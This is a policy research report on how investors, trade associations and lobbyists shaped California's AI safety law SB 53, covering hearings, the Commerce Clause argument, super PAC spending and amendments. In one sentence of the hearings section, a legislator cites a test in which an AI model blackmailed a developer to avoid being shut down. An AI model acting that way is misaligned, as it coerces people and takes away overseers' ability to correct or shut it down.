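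On 2 August 2024, Andreessen Horowitz sent Wiener a long reply, in which it set out its objections and wrote that its funds held investments in nearly 100 AI companies (a16z, 2024). Most of these objections no longer applied to SB 53 by the time Newsom signed it.

| Objection to SB 1047 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|
| The $100 million training-cost threshold would soon catch startups | Most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue |
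| Developers would have to certify risks under penalty of perjury | Civil penalties only |
| Penalties of 10% to 30% of computing costs, and possible orders to delete a model | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Third-party audits without agreed standards | No audits |
| Developers would need a "kill switch" | No such requirement |
| The bill burdened companies with no connection to California | Still no wording that limits the law to California |

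The firm had therefore lost its most alarming arguments, and it would have been hard to tell founders that SB 53 might send them to prison. This is probably part of why it campaigned less in 2025.

The investors also had political connections. According to *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024), the opponents of SB 1047 included Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz; Garry Tan, who runs Y Combinator; and Ron Conway, a San Francisco investor who had supported both Newsom and Wiener. Opponents also hired prominent lobbying firms, some of whose principals had ties to Newsom.

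That December, Martin Casado, an Andreessen Horowitz partner who had campaigned against the bill, said he wanted to step back (Brice, 2024, *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation conversation anymore*). His remark did not mean that the firm was leaving politics.

### A quieter year

In September 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed five opponents of SB 53 and four groups that wanted amendments. Neither this list nor the July list of six critics included Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator or the American Innovators Network. But the lists include only groups that file a position, and an investor can talk to a legislator without filing one.

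Venture-capital investors probably did some private lobbying against SB 53. In early September, Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reported that the industry was now making its case mostly in Wiener's office instead of in op-eds, complaining about needless paperwork, trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws. The article named Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator among the opponents of SB 1047, but did not identify who had raised the complaints about SB 53 with Wiener.

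The evidence that Andreessen Horowitz disliked the bill is stronger than the evidence of any changes it asked Wiener to make. An October newsletter from the nonprofit Project Liberty described the firm as an opponent of SB 53 that feared for the next generation of AI companies. Matt Perault, who works on the firm's AI policy, said in a later a16z podcast, *Catching Up on the Current Moment*, that when bills in California and New York were awaiting signature, "We were really focused on state stuff."

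Lobbying disclosures do not establish what venture-capital investors did against SB 53. *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reviewed state lobbying filings for the first half of the year and found that the American Innovators Network had spent $40,000. It names two bills on AI companions, AB 1064 and SB 243, among those the group lobbied on, but not SB 53. Even a complete list for those months would show little about opposition to SB 53, because Wiener did not add the bill's safety and reporting duties until 8 July. Filings for the third quarter, when the expanded bill went through the Assembly, were not yet public when Lima-Strong wrote.

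Andreessen Horowitz was meanwhile spending much more in Washington, where it supported a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Alamalhodaei (2025), in *a16z spends $1.49M in Washington lobbying, while rivals mostly sit out*, reported that the firm had spent $1.49 million on federal lobbying by late August, compared with $1.8 million in all of 2024. The ban would have blocked SB 53 and every similar state bill at once, so the firm had less reason to fight over the wording of any one of them.

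### The constitutional argument

On 2 September, ten days before the Assembly voted on SB 53, Andreessen Horowitz published *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025), which argued that many state AI bills might be unconstitutional. The post did not mention SB 53. Its main examples were New York's RAISE Act, a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, and California's AB 1018, on automated decisions about people. But *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*, an interview about SB 53, brought up the post as one of the industry's objections.

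The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Courts have long read an unwritten limit on the states into that power, and lawyers call this limit the dormant Commerce Clause. It can invalidate a state law even if Congress has passed no law on the subject. The doctrine has three parts:

- A state may not discriminate against businesses from other states.
- A state may not burden interstate commerce in a way that is "clearly excessive" compared with the local benefits. Courts call this Pike balancing, after a 1970 Supreme Court case.
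- A state may not regulate conduct that takes place wholly outside its borders.

Perault and Ramaswamy set the first part aside, because few AI bills discriminate openly. Most of their case depended on the second.

Perault later hosted an a16z panel discussion, *The Dormant Commerce Clause, Explained*, in which the appellate lawyer Paul Mezzina gave an example of how a state can fail the balancing test. Iowa once banned 65-foot truck trailers, which were standard in the rest of the Midwest, so trucking companies had to drive around the state or move their loads to smaller trucks. Iowa argued that the ban made its roads safer, but the court found the burden severe and did not believe the safety claim, since Iowa allowed 55-foot trailers that were just as dangerous. Mezzina thought judges were most comfortable striking down a law when its burden outweighed its benefit by this much.

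Perault and Ramaswamy applied the doctrine to AI bills in four steps:

1. **Much of the cost falls on other states.** The RAISE Act applied to any model deployed in New York. A developer in Washington State could therefore be liable because another company had used its model in a New York service. AB 1018 had no geographic limit at all.
2. **The cost is high, especially for startups.** A small company may have no lawyer to write safety protocols, carry out assessments and prepare disclosures. It might also neglect everyday safety problems while it studies catastrophic ones. As a parallel, they cited a study of Europe's privacy law in which profits fell by 12% at small companies and by less than 5% at large ones.
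3. **Companies cannot avoid the cost.** A developer can hardly keep a model out of one state, least of all if anyone can download it. Many AI products are free, so there is no price to raise. A developer also cannot write a safety policy that covers the risks in only one state.
4. **The local benefit is small.** The bills required paperwork, and a malicious developer could complete all of it and still release something harmful.

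They concluded that states should regulate harmful uses of AI within their borders, such as fraud and discrimination, and leave the national market for AI models to Congress.

The fourth step conflicts with their description of the RAISE Act. They wrote that the act did not include "a single provision" strengthening protection against unsafe AI, but they had already quoted its requirement that developers implement safeguards against unreasonable risks of critical harm. They later warned that New York could block the release of a model that posed such a risk. They can fairly argue that this power goes too far, but the bill required more than paperwork.

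Andreessen Horowitz had also changed its argument about whether companies could avoid a state's law by leaving. In 2024 the firm told Wiener that SB 1047 interfered with interstate commerce, but also that developers could avoid its burdens by moving out of California. In 2025 Perault and Ramaswamy argued that companies could not escape such laws by leaving. The later claim supports the constitutional case against these laws much better, because a burden that companies can easily avoid is less likely to be excessive.

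### The pork ruling and the case against SB 53

The main obstacle to this argument is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, a 2023 Supreme Court ruling. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in cruel conditions, and farmers in other states would have had to change their methods to keep selling there. The Court upheld the ban. As Perault and Ramaswamy acknowledged, it did not accept compliance costs alone as a sufficient burden, partly because farmers could choose to follow California's rules on all their farms, raise some pigs separately for California, or stop selling there.

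The ruling did not abolish the balancing test, which six of the nine justices wanted to keep. Its reasoning is also hard to apply. Mezzina told the panel that four justices had accepted that a company suffers no burden if it can change how it does business, and five had disagreed. Lower courts might still have to follow the four under the rules for interpreting divided decisions.

Perault and Ramaswamy argued that AI developers lack the farmers' options. A Lawfare article makes a similar case, noting that AI companies do not train a separate model for each state. If one state changes how a company trains its models, people in every other state get the changed model too.

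This distinction between AI and pork is reasonable, but it is a weak objection to SB 53, which prescribes no training method. The law requires a developer to publish its safety framework and follow it, and the same web page can serve readers in all 50 states. Limiting the disclosure to California would be difficult and would save a company almost nothing. Perault and Ramaswamy considered the power to block a release the bigger threat to startups, and SB 53 gives no one that power.

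The law is more vulnerable to a challenge over its reach outside California. Mezzina thought the pork ruling had left open whether a state can directly regulate conduct in other states, rather than sales within its own borders that affect other states. California could ban the sale of pork from badly treated pigs, but it might not be able to ban cruel farming in Iowa whenever the meat later reached California. SB 53 looks a little like the second kind of law, because it applies to anyone who trains a sufficiently large model, without specifying a location.

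The other two lawyers on the panel were cautious about how much this would help a challenger. William Jay objected to laws that require a company to file disclosures before releasing a model anywhere, calling them "the camel's nose into the tent". But he conceded that the paperwork might not be a very large burden if a court only balanced costs against benefits. Allon Kedem pointed out that a court could avoid the constitutional problem by interpreting such a law to cover only models sold or used within the state.

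OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, the developers most clearly covered by the full set of duties, all have their headquarters in California, and a state has an obvious interest in regulating companies based there. A frontier developer from another state would have a better claim, though even it would probably have many Californian customers.

Andreessen Horowitz later weakened its own case on the balancing test. In *The Evidence Gap*, Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) wrote that judges almost never have the data to weigh a law's costs and benefits well. If so, it is hard to see how the firm could have known in September 2025 that the costs of state AI laws were likely to outweigh the benefits. Limited evidence would usually help the state, because a challenger has to show that the burden is clearly excessive. The dissenting justices in the pork case cited an estimated price increase of 9.2%,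 but Perault and Ramaswamy gave no comparable figure for the RAISE Act's cost to developers.

The argument spread anyway. The policy analyst Adam Thierer cited the post in testimony to Congress. Vanderbilt Law School's *HAL 9000 Among the Several States* called it ironic that the Commerce Clause might now strike down the state laws that Congress had spared by rejecting the ten-year ban. A plausible threat of a lawsuit can matter to a legislator even if the state would probably win, because a court case takes years and costs money. The argument did not stop SB 53, which passed both houses within two weeks of the post.

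### Does the law hurt startups?

When Newsom signed the bill, Collin McCune, Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs, warned that it "risks squeezing out startups, slowing innovation" and entrenching the biggest companies, according to Fortune (2025). Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law* reported that McCune also praised the bill's provisions for startups.

Those provisions make the warning difficult to support. Very few startups can afford to cross the compute threshold. One that does has only the lighter duties, such as publishing a basic transparency report, until its yearly revenue passes $500 million. Until then, it is exempt from duties such as running an anonymous reporting channel for staff. Gizmodo's *California Lawmakers Once Again Challenge Newsom's Tech Ties With AI Bill* attributes this lighter treatment partly to requests from the technology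 industry. The law therefore places its heaviest direct burden on the companies that McCune said it would entrench.

In its 2024 letter, Andreessen Horowitz wrote that several startups it had funded had each received well over $100 million to train models. Such a company might cross the compute threshold long before it had much revenue, but it could surely afford to write a short report, given what it was spending on computing.

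The letter also made a better point by citing an estimate that the computation used to train AI models was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a developer now using a tenth of the threshold would pass it in about 20 months. The threshold will therefore cover more startups over time unless the Legislature raises it, although the revenue test would still exempt them from most of the duties.

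McCune's objection to the precedent is stronger. In a comment to Reuters, republished by Industry Insider, he called the precedent the bill's "biggest danger" because other states might follow and leave startups with 50 sets of rules. A small company could manage one short report but struggle with many different definitions and deadlines.

SB 53 partly avoids this. It stops cities and counties from adopting their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and the Office of Emergency Services can accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal standard. But California cannot control other states' laws, and most of the harm McCune described would come from them. If other states copied SB 53 closely, including its thresholds, their laws would affect few startups.

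McCune also wanted lawmakers to "target harmful uses" through consumer protection laws and "not dictate how technologists build technology", according to *California Builds AI Regulatory Regime*. BSA had made the same argument in August, and it is no stronger here when applied to the catastrophic harms that SB 53 covers.

### The American Innovators Network

Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator led the American Innovators Network, a new coalition of AI startups and entrepreneurs. The coalition let the two investors lobby in the name of "Little Tech", Andreessen Horowitz's term for startups and entrepreneurs. This was politically useful because legislators are likely to have more sympathy for small companies than for a firm managing billions of dollars.

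The American Innovators Network's most visible work in California was against bills by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly privacy committee. Lima-Strong found that the network spent over $50,000 in three months on more than 90 digital ads about California politics. Over two dozen attacked AB 1064, which would have restricted AI companions for children, and dozens more attacked another of Bauer-Kahan's AI bills. The network also asked Newsom to veto AB 1064 and SB 243. He signed SB 243. When he vetoed AB 1064 on 13 October, the American Innovators Network (2025) praised his leadership.

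The choice of targets makes sense for startups. Many more small companies build chatbots than train frontier models. SB 53 would have imposed no requirements on most of them, but AB 1064 could have made some stop offering a product to children.

CalMatters' *American Innovators Network (AIN)*, a database page on the group's positions and testimony, lists opposition to AB 1018, AB 412 and three bills on children's use of technology, but nothing on SB 53. The page also omits AB 1064 and SB 243, which the group certainly lobbied on, so the absence of SB 53 does not prove that the group ignored it.

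The American Innovators Network did comment once SB 53 was law. In *“Little Tech” Responds to Governor Newsom Signing SB 53 Into Law* (2025), its executive director, Vanessa Day, shared the aim of greater transparency but worried that regulating models would lead to "a patchwork of 50-state compliance regimes". She did not identify any provision that would harm a startup directly. The statement was far milder than the letters of 2024, and it is the clearest record of the group's view of the bill.

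The network also adopted Andreessen Horowitz's constitutional argument. In December 2025 the law firm Arnold & Porter wrote it a memo, *Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*. The network's *AIN Outlines Constitutional Guardrails to Protect Little Tech* highlighted a 2025 appeals court decision against a Minnesota law on drug prices. The court held that Minnesota could not control the price of sales outside the state. Perault and Ramaswamy had used the same case. The decision is good evidence that courts still enforce limits on a state's reach after the pork ruling, but setting prices in another state is a much greater intrusion than requiring a company to publish a safety plan.

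### Leading the Future

Andreessen Horowitz made a much larger commitment to elections. In late August 2025 it helped launch Leading the Future, a super PAC network with $100 million behind it. A super PAC is a political committee that can spend unlimited sums for or against candidates but cannot give them money or coordinate its spending with them. *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million push against tougher AI laws* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) lists the other backers as OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway, and the AI company Perplexity. The network planned to support friendly politicians in both parties and oppose those it saw as holding back AI, beginning in California, New York, Illinois and Ohio.

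SB 53 was on the Assembly's suspense file when the fund launched. Within days, on 29 August, the Appropriations Committee removed the third-party audits from the bill. Every Assembly seat would be up for election in 2026, so members had reason to pay attention to a fund of that size.

The dates alone are weak evidence that the super PAC influenced the amendment. CTA and BSA had both asked earlier in August for the audits to be removed, and the network's leaders were talking about the 2026 midterms, not about SB 53. If they hoped to scare legislators out of supporting the bill, they failed, because it passed the Assembly easily. Conway was also a longtime ally of Newsom, and Transformer suggested he might persuade the governor that SB 53 was too similar to SB 1047, but Newsom signed the bill.

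*It's Round 2 in California* reported that Wiener planned to run for Nancy Pelosi's seat in Congress and had already clashed with Andreessen Horowitz. He could have reduced his political risk by dropping the bill or letting it stall, but he carried it to the governor's desk.

In January, Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) reported that the super PAC had raised $50.8 million, including $12.5 million each from the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. In April, Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026) reported that the PAC had over $51 million in cash on hand after the two founders donated $25 million.

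It was modeled on Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that Andreessen Horowitz had also funded. In 2024 Fairshake spent $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio and $10 million against Katie Porter, a Senate candidate in California, and both lost. A few defeats like these can make other politicians cautious even if a super PAC spends nothing against them.

Leading the Future tried the same approach against Alex Bores, a New York Assembly member who had co-sponsored legislation to regulate AI and was running for Congress. The attacks seem to have helped him. Piper (2026), in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, wrote on 22 June that Bores had gained support after the attacks. Piper argued that Fairshake had succeeded because few voters cared about cryptocurrency, whereas Americans were beginning to care intensely about AI. An ad attacking a candidate for wanting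 to regulate AI could therefore make some voters like the candidate more. Piper was writing over four months before the midterms, too early to judge the super PAC's record in the general election.

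## How did the groups reach lawmakers through hearings, meetings and paid lobbyists?

Supporters and opponents of SB 53 had only a few minutes each to speak at public hearings, and most of the bargaining took place in private. The first known testimony against the bill came on 16 July 2025, about a week after Wiener expanded it. By then CalChamber had been in contact with his office for more than six months. State lobbying reports give some idea of what companies and associations spent in Sacramento, but not of how much they spent on SB 53.

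| Hearing | Main witnesses in favour | Others in favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July | Teri Olle, Nathan Calvin | Secure AI Project, University of California, Oakland Privacy | None |
| 16 July | Steve Newman, Teri Olle | Secure AI Project, Encode, California Federation of Labor Unions, University of California, TechEquity Action, Abundance Network, Transparency Coalition | CalChamber, TechNet, Chamber of Progress, CCIA, Bay Area Council |
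| 11 September | Adam Billen, Teri Olle | Secure AI Project, Anthropic, Omidyar Network | CalChamber, TechNet, CCIA, Chamber of Progress |

### The hearings before anyone objected

The Senate Judiciary Committee put SB 53 on its consent calendar on 8 April, according to CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2025), so neither side had to argue its case there. The Assembly Judiciary Committee held a fuller hearing on 1 July, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2025). Wiener began by thanking the sponsors for helping to defeat the proposed federal ban on state AI laws, which the US Senate had rejected 99 to 1.

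Olle spoke about CalCompute. She said Stanford had 300 of the specialised chips needed for AI, while Microsoft had 1.8 million. She repeated this comparison at both later hearings. She also described Empire AI, New York's public cluster, where more than 200 researchers were working on projects such as climate models and cancer diagnosis.

Calvin, speaking for Encode before any opponent had testified, defended the whistleblower protections by repeating the April coalition letter's argument that dangerous conduct at an AI company might not break any law. He also presented the protections' narrow scope as a strength. They covered only employees of very large developers, only extreme risks, and only reports made to responsible colleagues, federal authorities or the attorney general.

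The only pressure at this hearing was to make the bill stronger. Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the privacy committee and also sat on the Judiciary Committee, asked why a risk had to threaten a hundred lives before an employee could safely report it, which she said "seems like a lot." She also mentioned a test in which a model blackmailed a developer to avoid being shut down.

### The first opposing testimony

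On 16 July Wiener brought Newman, whose startup Writely became Google Docs, as a main witness. Newman told the privacy committee that building AI was "as much alchemy as engineering" and that the bill would supply missing information about its risks. He cited OpenAI's warning that its systems would soon be capable of posing a meaningful risk of severe harm. Newman had sold companies to Google and Apple, which made him a good choice to answer the charge that the bill would hurt innovation. But Olle used the other two minutes to discuss CalCompute, which hardly anyone opposed, so Newman was the only supporting witness who argued for the new safety duties.

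Ronak Daylami of CalChamber and Robert Boykin of TechNet mostly summarised the associations' letter. Daylami also objected to the third-party audits that the committee was adding to the bill that day. She said nobody understood the technology better than its developers, and that a "cottage industry" of auditors would not make it safer. But the audits were mainly meant to check whether developers kept their promises, and expertise alone does not guarantee that they will.

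Boykin complained that once a company crossed the compute threshold, the bill would apply to all its models, including small ones that posed little risk. The bill reduced this problem by letting a company exclude models with no material catastrophic risk from its safety protocol. Boykin also suggested that incident reporting might work better at the national level.

The other opponents had time for only a sentence or so. Robert Singleton of Chamber of Progress said, "We love CalCompute but remain opposed to the rest of the bill." The Bay Area Council's representative said it was opposed "at this time", although the council was not on the committee's list of opponents. Bauer-Kahan told Wiener that the line of opponents was shorter than the one against SB 1047.

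The legislators' questions probably mattered more to the associations than their own testimony. Jacqui Irwin, who had not voted for SB 1047, complained that members got about a week to review the expanded bill and a 53-page analysis. She voted for SB 53 but told Wiener to spend the next two months working out his differences with the opposition. She also said she would look at the bill again when it reached the floor, which gave the associations some leverage.

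Diane Dixon, the committee's Republican vice-chair, worried that companies were not cooperating. Wiener replied that he had been talking to CalChamber and to large and small companies. He said some people in the industry sincerely wanted good safety rules, while others would oppose "the most minimal thing". Alexandra Macedo, another Republican, had supported the bill in the Judiciary Committee. She did not vote this time, but said she looked forward to supporting it on the floor.

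Bauer-Kahan then asked the opponents whether they had objected to the earlier version. Daylami answered that CalChamber had taken no position on it, but had been talking to Wiener's office "quite extensively since even before the introduction". Bauer-Kahan later said she knew they had not opposed the whistleblower protections, because those were already in the earlier bill. This was an overstatement, because CalChamber could have had objections without taking a position, and the associations' letter of 12 July had criticised those protections.

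### A short second hearing

The associations said even less on 11 September. Daylami spoke briefly for CalChamber, and then TechNet, CCIA and Chamber of Progress each said they agreed with the other associations. None of the four named a provision it still wanted changed.

Dixon instead raised the weakness that the associations had emphasised in their letters. She asked whether malicious developers would obey the law at all, and pointed out that those with less than $500 million in revenue would be "under the radar". According to CalMatters' transcript, Wiener replied that smaller developers would still have simpler duties, and that he did not want to treat startups the same way as Google, Meta or OpenAI. He conceded that someone could always ignore the law. Bauer-Kahan added that whistleblowers could help, because dangerous developers would not identify themselves.

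Joe Patterson asked how the law would apply to companies outside California. Wiener said it would apply to anyone doing business in the state. That was a reasonable description of his intent, but the bill did not limit its reach to those doing business in California.

Dixon also asked why the large platforms had taken no position. Wiener said that he could not speak for them and that they were not in the room. But Anthropic's lobbyist had declared support a few minutes earlier, and CCIA, which represents Amazon, Google and Meta, had just opposed the bill. Johnson's CalMatters guide to the bill, *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*, listed OpenAI as an opponent too, though Jason Kwon later denied this. Because the associations did most of the talking, legislators could hardly tell where any one company stood.

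Macedo cast the only vote against the bill, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Assembly Committee Rollcalls* (2025). She did not explain at the hearing why she had changed her mind. Dixon asked the most sceptical questions at both hearings but voted for the bill each time.

### Talks with Wiener and the governor's office

Wiener had tried to consult opponents early on SB 1047, with little success. In *Scaling Laws* (2025), a Lawfare podcast with Frazier and Rozenshtein, he said he had published an outline of that bill in 2023 and texted the link to venture capitalists and senior technology executives. "You could hear a pin drop," he recalled. He also sent a draft to several people who later opposed the bill, and some of them told him it looked reasonable. The public fight did not begin until months after he introduced the bill, when a few large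 Twitter accounts attacked it. This is Wiener's account, and critics at the time accused him of listening to only one side.

The evidence of early consultation on SB 53 is better, because CalChamber confirmed it while opposing the bill. Wiener told the July hearing that his office had been "incessantly pestering" the industry for proposals. He had circulated an outline of possible additions soon after the working group published its final report.

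That month he wrote to several AI companies asking for "feedback and suggestions to improve this bill", according to a Politico report cited by the San Francisco Public Press. His staff confirmed to the Public Press that he had talked with TechNet before legislators voted on the bill. His spokesman, Erik Mebust, said Anthropic had provided "technical assistance". These statements don't show what TechNet or Anthropic asked for.

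Bauer-Kahan told the July hearing that she had also spoken privately to some of the companies Wiener was consulting. Her committee was writing its own amendments, so this gave the companies a second way to influence the bill's text.

Negotiations continued in late August, while the bill was on the suspense file. Wiener said he was negotiating with opponents in the technology industry before the Appropriations Committee's decision, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025).

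Technology companies had used the appropriations stage effectively the year before. Pluribus News reported that Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal's bill to fine social media companies for harming children had passed unanimously until it reached the Senate Appropriations Committee. The committee lowered the fines and made violations harder to prove, and its amendments were close to what Meta had recommended. Lowenthal dropped the bill and said opponents had deliberately targeted the appropriations process. This case does not show, however, who persuaded the Assembly's appropriations committee to amend SB 53.

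The governor's staff joined the negotiations too. In July Wiener said that talks with the administration had begun, and that after the veto of SB 1047 he had to make sure it was "on board". Billen told the September hearing that the final amendments came from negotiations with the administration and stakeholders. Encode told Johnson that the governor's office had helped shape the amendments.

Encode had a reason to emphasise this, because a bill that Newsom's staff had helped write would look more likely to become law. But Wiener gave the same account, so it is probably accurate. Neither said which changes the governor's staff had requested. CTA and OpenAI had both written to Newsom or his office during the summer, so any of those changes could have started as an industry request.

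Sunny Gandhi of Encode, a sponsor of the bill, gave the clearest description of a private demand. He told the Public Press that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about the harm they could suffer if the law protected insiders who revealed proprietary information. He thought they had a point, because people might use broad protections unfairly. As a sponsor's employee, Gandhi had little reason to invent pressure from the other side. But he named no company, and the trade associations had raised a similar concern about trade secrets in July.

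Wiener also described arguments about which agency should administer the law. He told Frazier and colleagues that stakeholders favour some agencies and dislike others, and that the agencies often do not want the work. He said that settling on the Office of Emergency Services had been "a process", but did not say who had argued for or against it.

Andreessen Horowitz may also have lobbied privately. The Public Press cited a Rolling Stone report that "the company", apparently the venture-capital firm, had worked to weaken SB 53, but did not say how.

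### What the lobbying reports reveal

California requires lobbying firms, and organisations that employ lobbyists, to file quarterly reports. These list total payments and the bills lobbied on, but not the amount spent on each bill. An association that spent three months on SB 53 could therefore file much the same report as one that raised it in a single meeting. The reports also omit which legislators a lobbyist met and what changes the client wanted.

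Lobbying reports are quarterly, and the whole dispute over SB 53's safety duties, from July to September, falls within one reporting period. Even a precise total for that quarter could not show whether a group lobbied mainly before the July hearing, during the suspense-file negotiations or after the September amendments.

Searching the reports can also produce false matches. The California Target Book, a political reference service, warns users that the reports identify bills only by number. The Legislature reuses numbers every session, so a report that mentions "SB 53" may refer to an older bill.

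The available lobbying totals for 2025 are mostly for AI companies. Piedmont Exedra's *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than $200,000 lobbying the state, in the first year it reported any such spending. OpenAI spent more than $155,000, up from nearly $140,000 in 2024. Anthropic, the one large developer that publicly backed SB 53, therefore spent more than OpenAI, although both totals include work on other bills.

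These sums are small by Sacramento's standards. Clients of all kinds paid lobbying firms more than $83.5 million in the first three months of 2026, according to Capitol Weekly's *Spending on lobbying firms topped $83.5 million in Q1 2026* (2026). That figure excludes what organisations pay their own staff to lobby, because it comes from a form that only lobbying firms file.

Comparable 2025 lobbying totals for CalChamber, TechNet, CCIA and the three sponsors are not readily available and would have to be compiled from each group's filings. Without them, it is impossible to say how much one side outspent the other. The totals might not help much anyway, because CalChamber lobbies on bills across the whole economy. On 1 July, nobody opposed SB 53 in committee, but CalChamber's representatives told the same committee that they opposed two other bills, on pricing algorithms and antitrust penalties.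 A small group such as Encode might have spent far less in total but a much larger share of it on SB 53.

Professional lobbyists worked on both sides. Anthropic hired the Sacramento firm Niemela Pappas & Associates. Meagan Subers spoke for the Secure AI Project in July and for the Omidyar Network in September. Alicia Priego represented Chamber of Progress in September. On 1 July, she had spoken against the bill on pricing algorithms for both Chamber of Progress and the rental-software company RealPage. Lobbyists with several clients may already know the legislators and staff involved, which can help a small organisation that cannot afford a full-time lobbyist.

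Lobbying totals also omit behested payments, California's term for money given to nonprofits at an official's request, which companies can use to build relationships with officials. Piedmont Exedra counted 34 such payments by Meta, totaling $1,245,000, at the request of Newsom and legislators from both parties. That is several times what OpenAI and Anthropic together spent on lobbying in 2025, though nothing links the payments to SB 53.

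### The records request

The Senate Rules Committee released letters to the San Francisco Public Press from dozens of organisations and companies, including opponents who objected strongly to the early whistleblower protections. The committee released no direct communications with Wiener or his staff, citing a legal exemption that permits, but does not require, the Legislature to withhold such records.

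The newspaper also asked Wiener's chief of staff, legislative director and communications director who had made the late changes and why. None answered. Wiener seemed unsure of some of the changes' effects. When a reporter asked him in November whether the law protected employees who raised a concern before any harm occurred, he said, "I think it would be before or after." The Public Press found that employees had this protection only if they were warning of a catastrophe.

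The letters are good evidence of what the associations wanted, but not of what persuaded Wiener. If he made a change CalChamber had requested in writing, he might have been responding to CalChamber, to a company that wanted the same thing, or to the governor's staff, or he might have decided that the objection was right. The withheld messages could help show which explanation is right, although they would not cover anything people agreed to by phone or in person.

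## Which amendments answered the opponents' demands?

Wiener met many of the opponents' demands on definitions and disclosure, but few on company size and enforcement. Between July and September 2025 he dropped the third-party audits, ended the Attorney General's power to redraw the bill's scope, narrowed the definition of catastrophic risk and took contractors out of the whistleblower protections. He kept the revenue test, the 15-day deadline for incident reports and the special whistleblower rules, and gave companies no grace period for correcting violations. It is hard to show that any demand caused a change, because AI companies and the governor's staff were negotiating at the same time.

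### The committee's list of changes

For the 11 September hearing, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed 13 ways the bill had become narrower since July, introducing the list with the words "to address opposition concerns". This is the most direct official statement that the opponents influenced the text.

Nine of the 13 changes correspond to a specific request or criticism from the opponents. They concern audits, the Attorney General's power, the risk definitions, exempt risks, the detail of safety plans, smaller models, incident reports, false statements and contractors.

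The other four amendments are harder to match to the opponents' demands. Staff included the increase in the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, although CalChamber, TechNet and CCIA had argued against judging developers by their size at all. They also included a ban on local AI safety rules, a lower maximum penalty, and a switch from public to confidential reports on models that companies use internally. The switch fits the opponents' general wish to publish less, but the three associations disliked the confidential reports too.

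The committee's phrase is therefore good evidence about the package as a whole, but weaker evidence about any one change. Staff did not say which opponents they meant. When they repeated the list in a later analysis for the full Assembly, they called the changes "recent amendments" and gave no reason for them, perhaps only to save space.

The list also leaves out some concessions. Under the final law, a company can put the required information in a model card instead of a separate report, as CalChamber and its allies had asked. It can also amend an incident report if it learns more later, which partly answers their complaint about the 15-day deadline.

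### The July amendments went the other way

The committee's list compares the September bill with a version that the same committee had made stricter in July. Bloomberg Law reported at the time that the committee had added requirements "despite renewed tech objections". According to the committee's July analysis, Wiener agreed to these additions, among others:

- Developers would undergo yearly third-party audits from 2030.
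- A risk would count as catastrophic if it threatened more than 50 people instead of more than 100. Bauer-Kahan had complained about the higher number two weeks earlier.
- Developers would set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and tell the Attorney General when a model first crossed one.
- Developers would disclose whether they could promptly shut down the models they controlled.
- Developers would explain their reasons for releasing any new model covered by their safety protocol. The 8 July text had required this only if the release posed a catastrophic risk.
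- Developers would report incidents that posed an imminent danger to life within 24 hours.
- The ban on false statements would extend to what a developer said about following its own safety protocol.

The package also contained some concessions. The committee added the $100 million revenue threshold, exempted incident reports from public-records requests, and gave companies 30 days to correct a first minor violation. It also replaced the broad category "a serious or violent felony" with a shorter list of crimes. Staff noted that Anthropic had recently used the same $100 million figure in its proposal for transparency rules, so Anthropic may have influenced the threshold more than the trade associations did.

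The final law kept the 50-person threshold, the 24-hour rule, the capability thresholds and the wider ban on false statements. It left out the audits, the disclosure about shutdowns, the reports on newly crossed thresholds and the explanations for each release.

How much the opponents appear to have won depends partly on when each provision entered the bill. CalChamber's coalition wrote its first letter on 12 July, before the bill required any audits. When Wiener removed the audit requirement, he restored the bill's position on audits at the time of that letter. By contrast, the amendments on contractors and the Attorney General's power removed provisions that had been in the 8 July text.

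### The demands compared with the final law

In the table, "the three associations" are CalChamber, TechNet and CCIA. The July column describes the bill after the committee's amendments, and the next column describes the version that the California Legislature passed and Newsom signed.

| Demand | Who made it | July text | Final law | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the audits | CalChamber, CTA, BSA | Yearly from 2030 | No audits | Met |
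| Limit the Attorney General's power over scope | The three associations | Attorney General may redefine "large developer" | Department of Technology advises the Legislature yearly | Met |
| Simplify the risk definitions | The three associations | Separate definition of "dangerous capability"; harm from an "incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | Capabilities listed within "catastrophic risk"; harm from a single incident | Mostly met |
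| Exclude six kinds of risk | The three associations | None excluded | Three excluded, one narrowed | Partly met |
| Focus on frontier models | The three associations | All of a large developer's foundation models, unless it explains why some cannot pose a catastrophic risk | Only models above 10^26 operations, except in the whistleblower rules | Mostly met |
| Require less detail in safety plans | The three associations | Described "in specific detail" | Describes how the company "approaches" each subject | Met |
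| Accept model cards | The three associations | Separate, detailed transparency report | Model cards accepted; summaries of risk assessments | Met |
| Do not define contractors as employees | The three associations | Contractors count as employees | Contractors not protected | Met, and exceeded |
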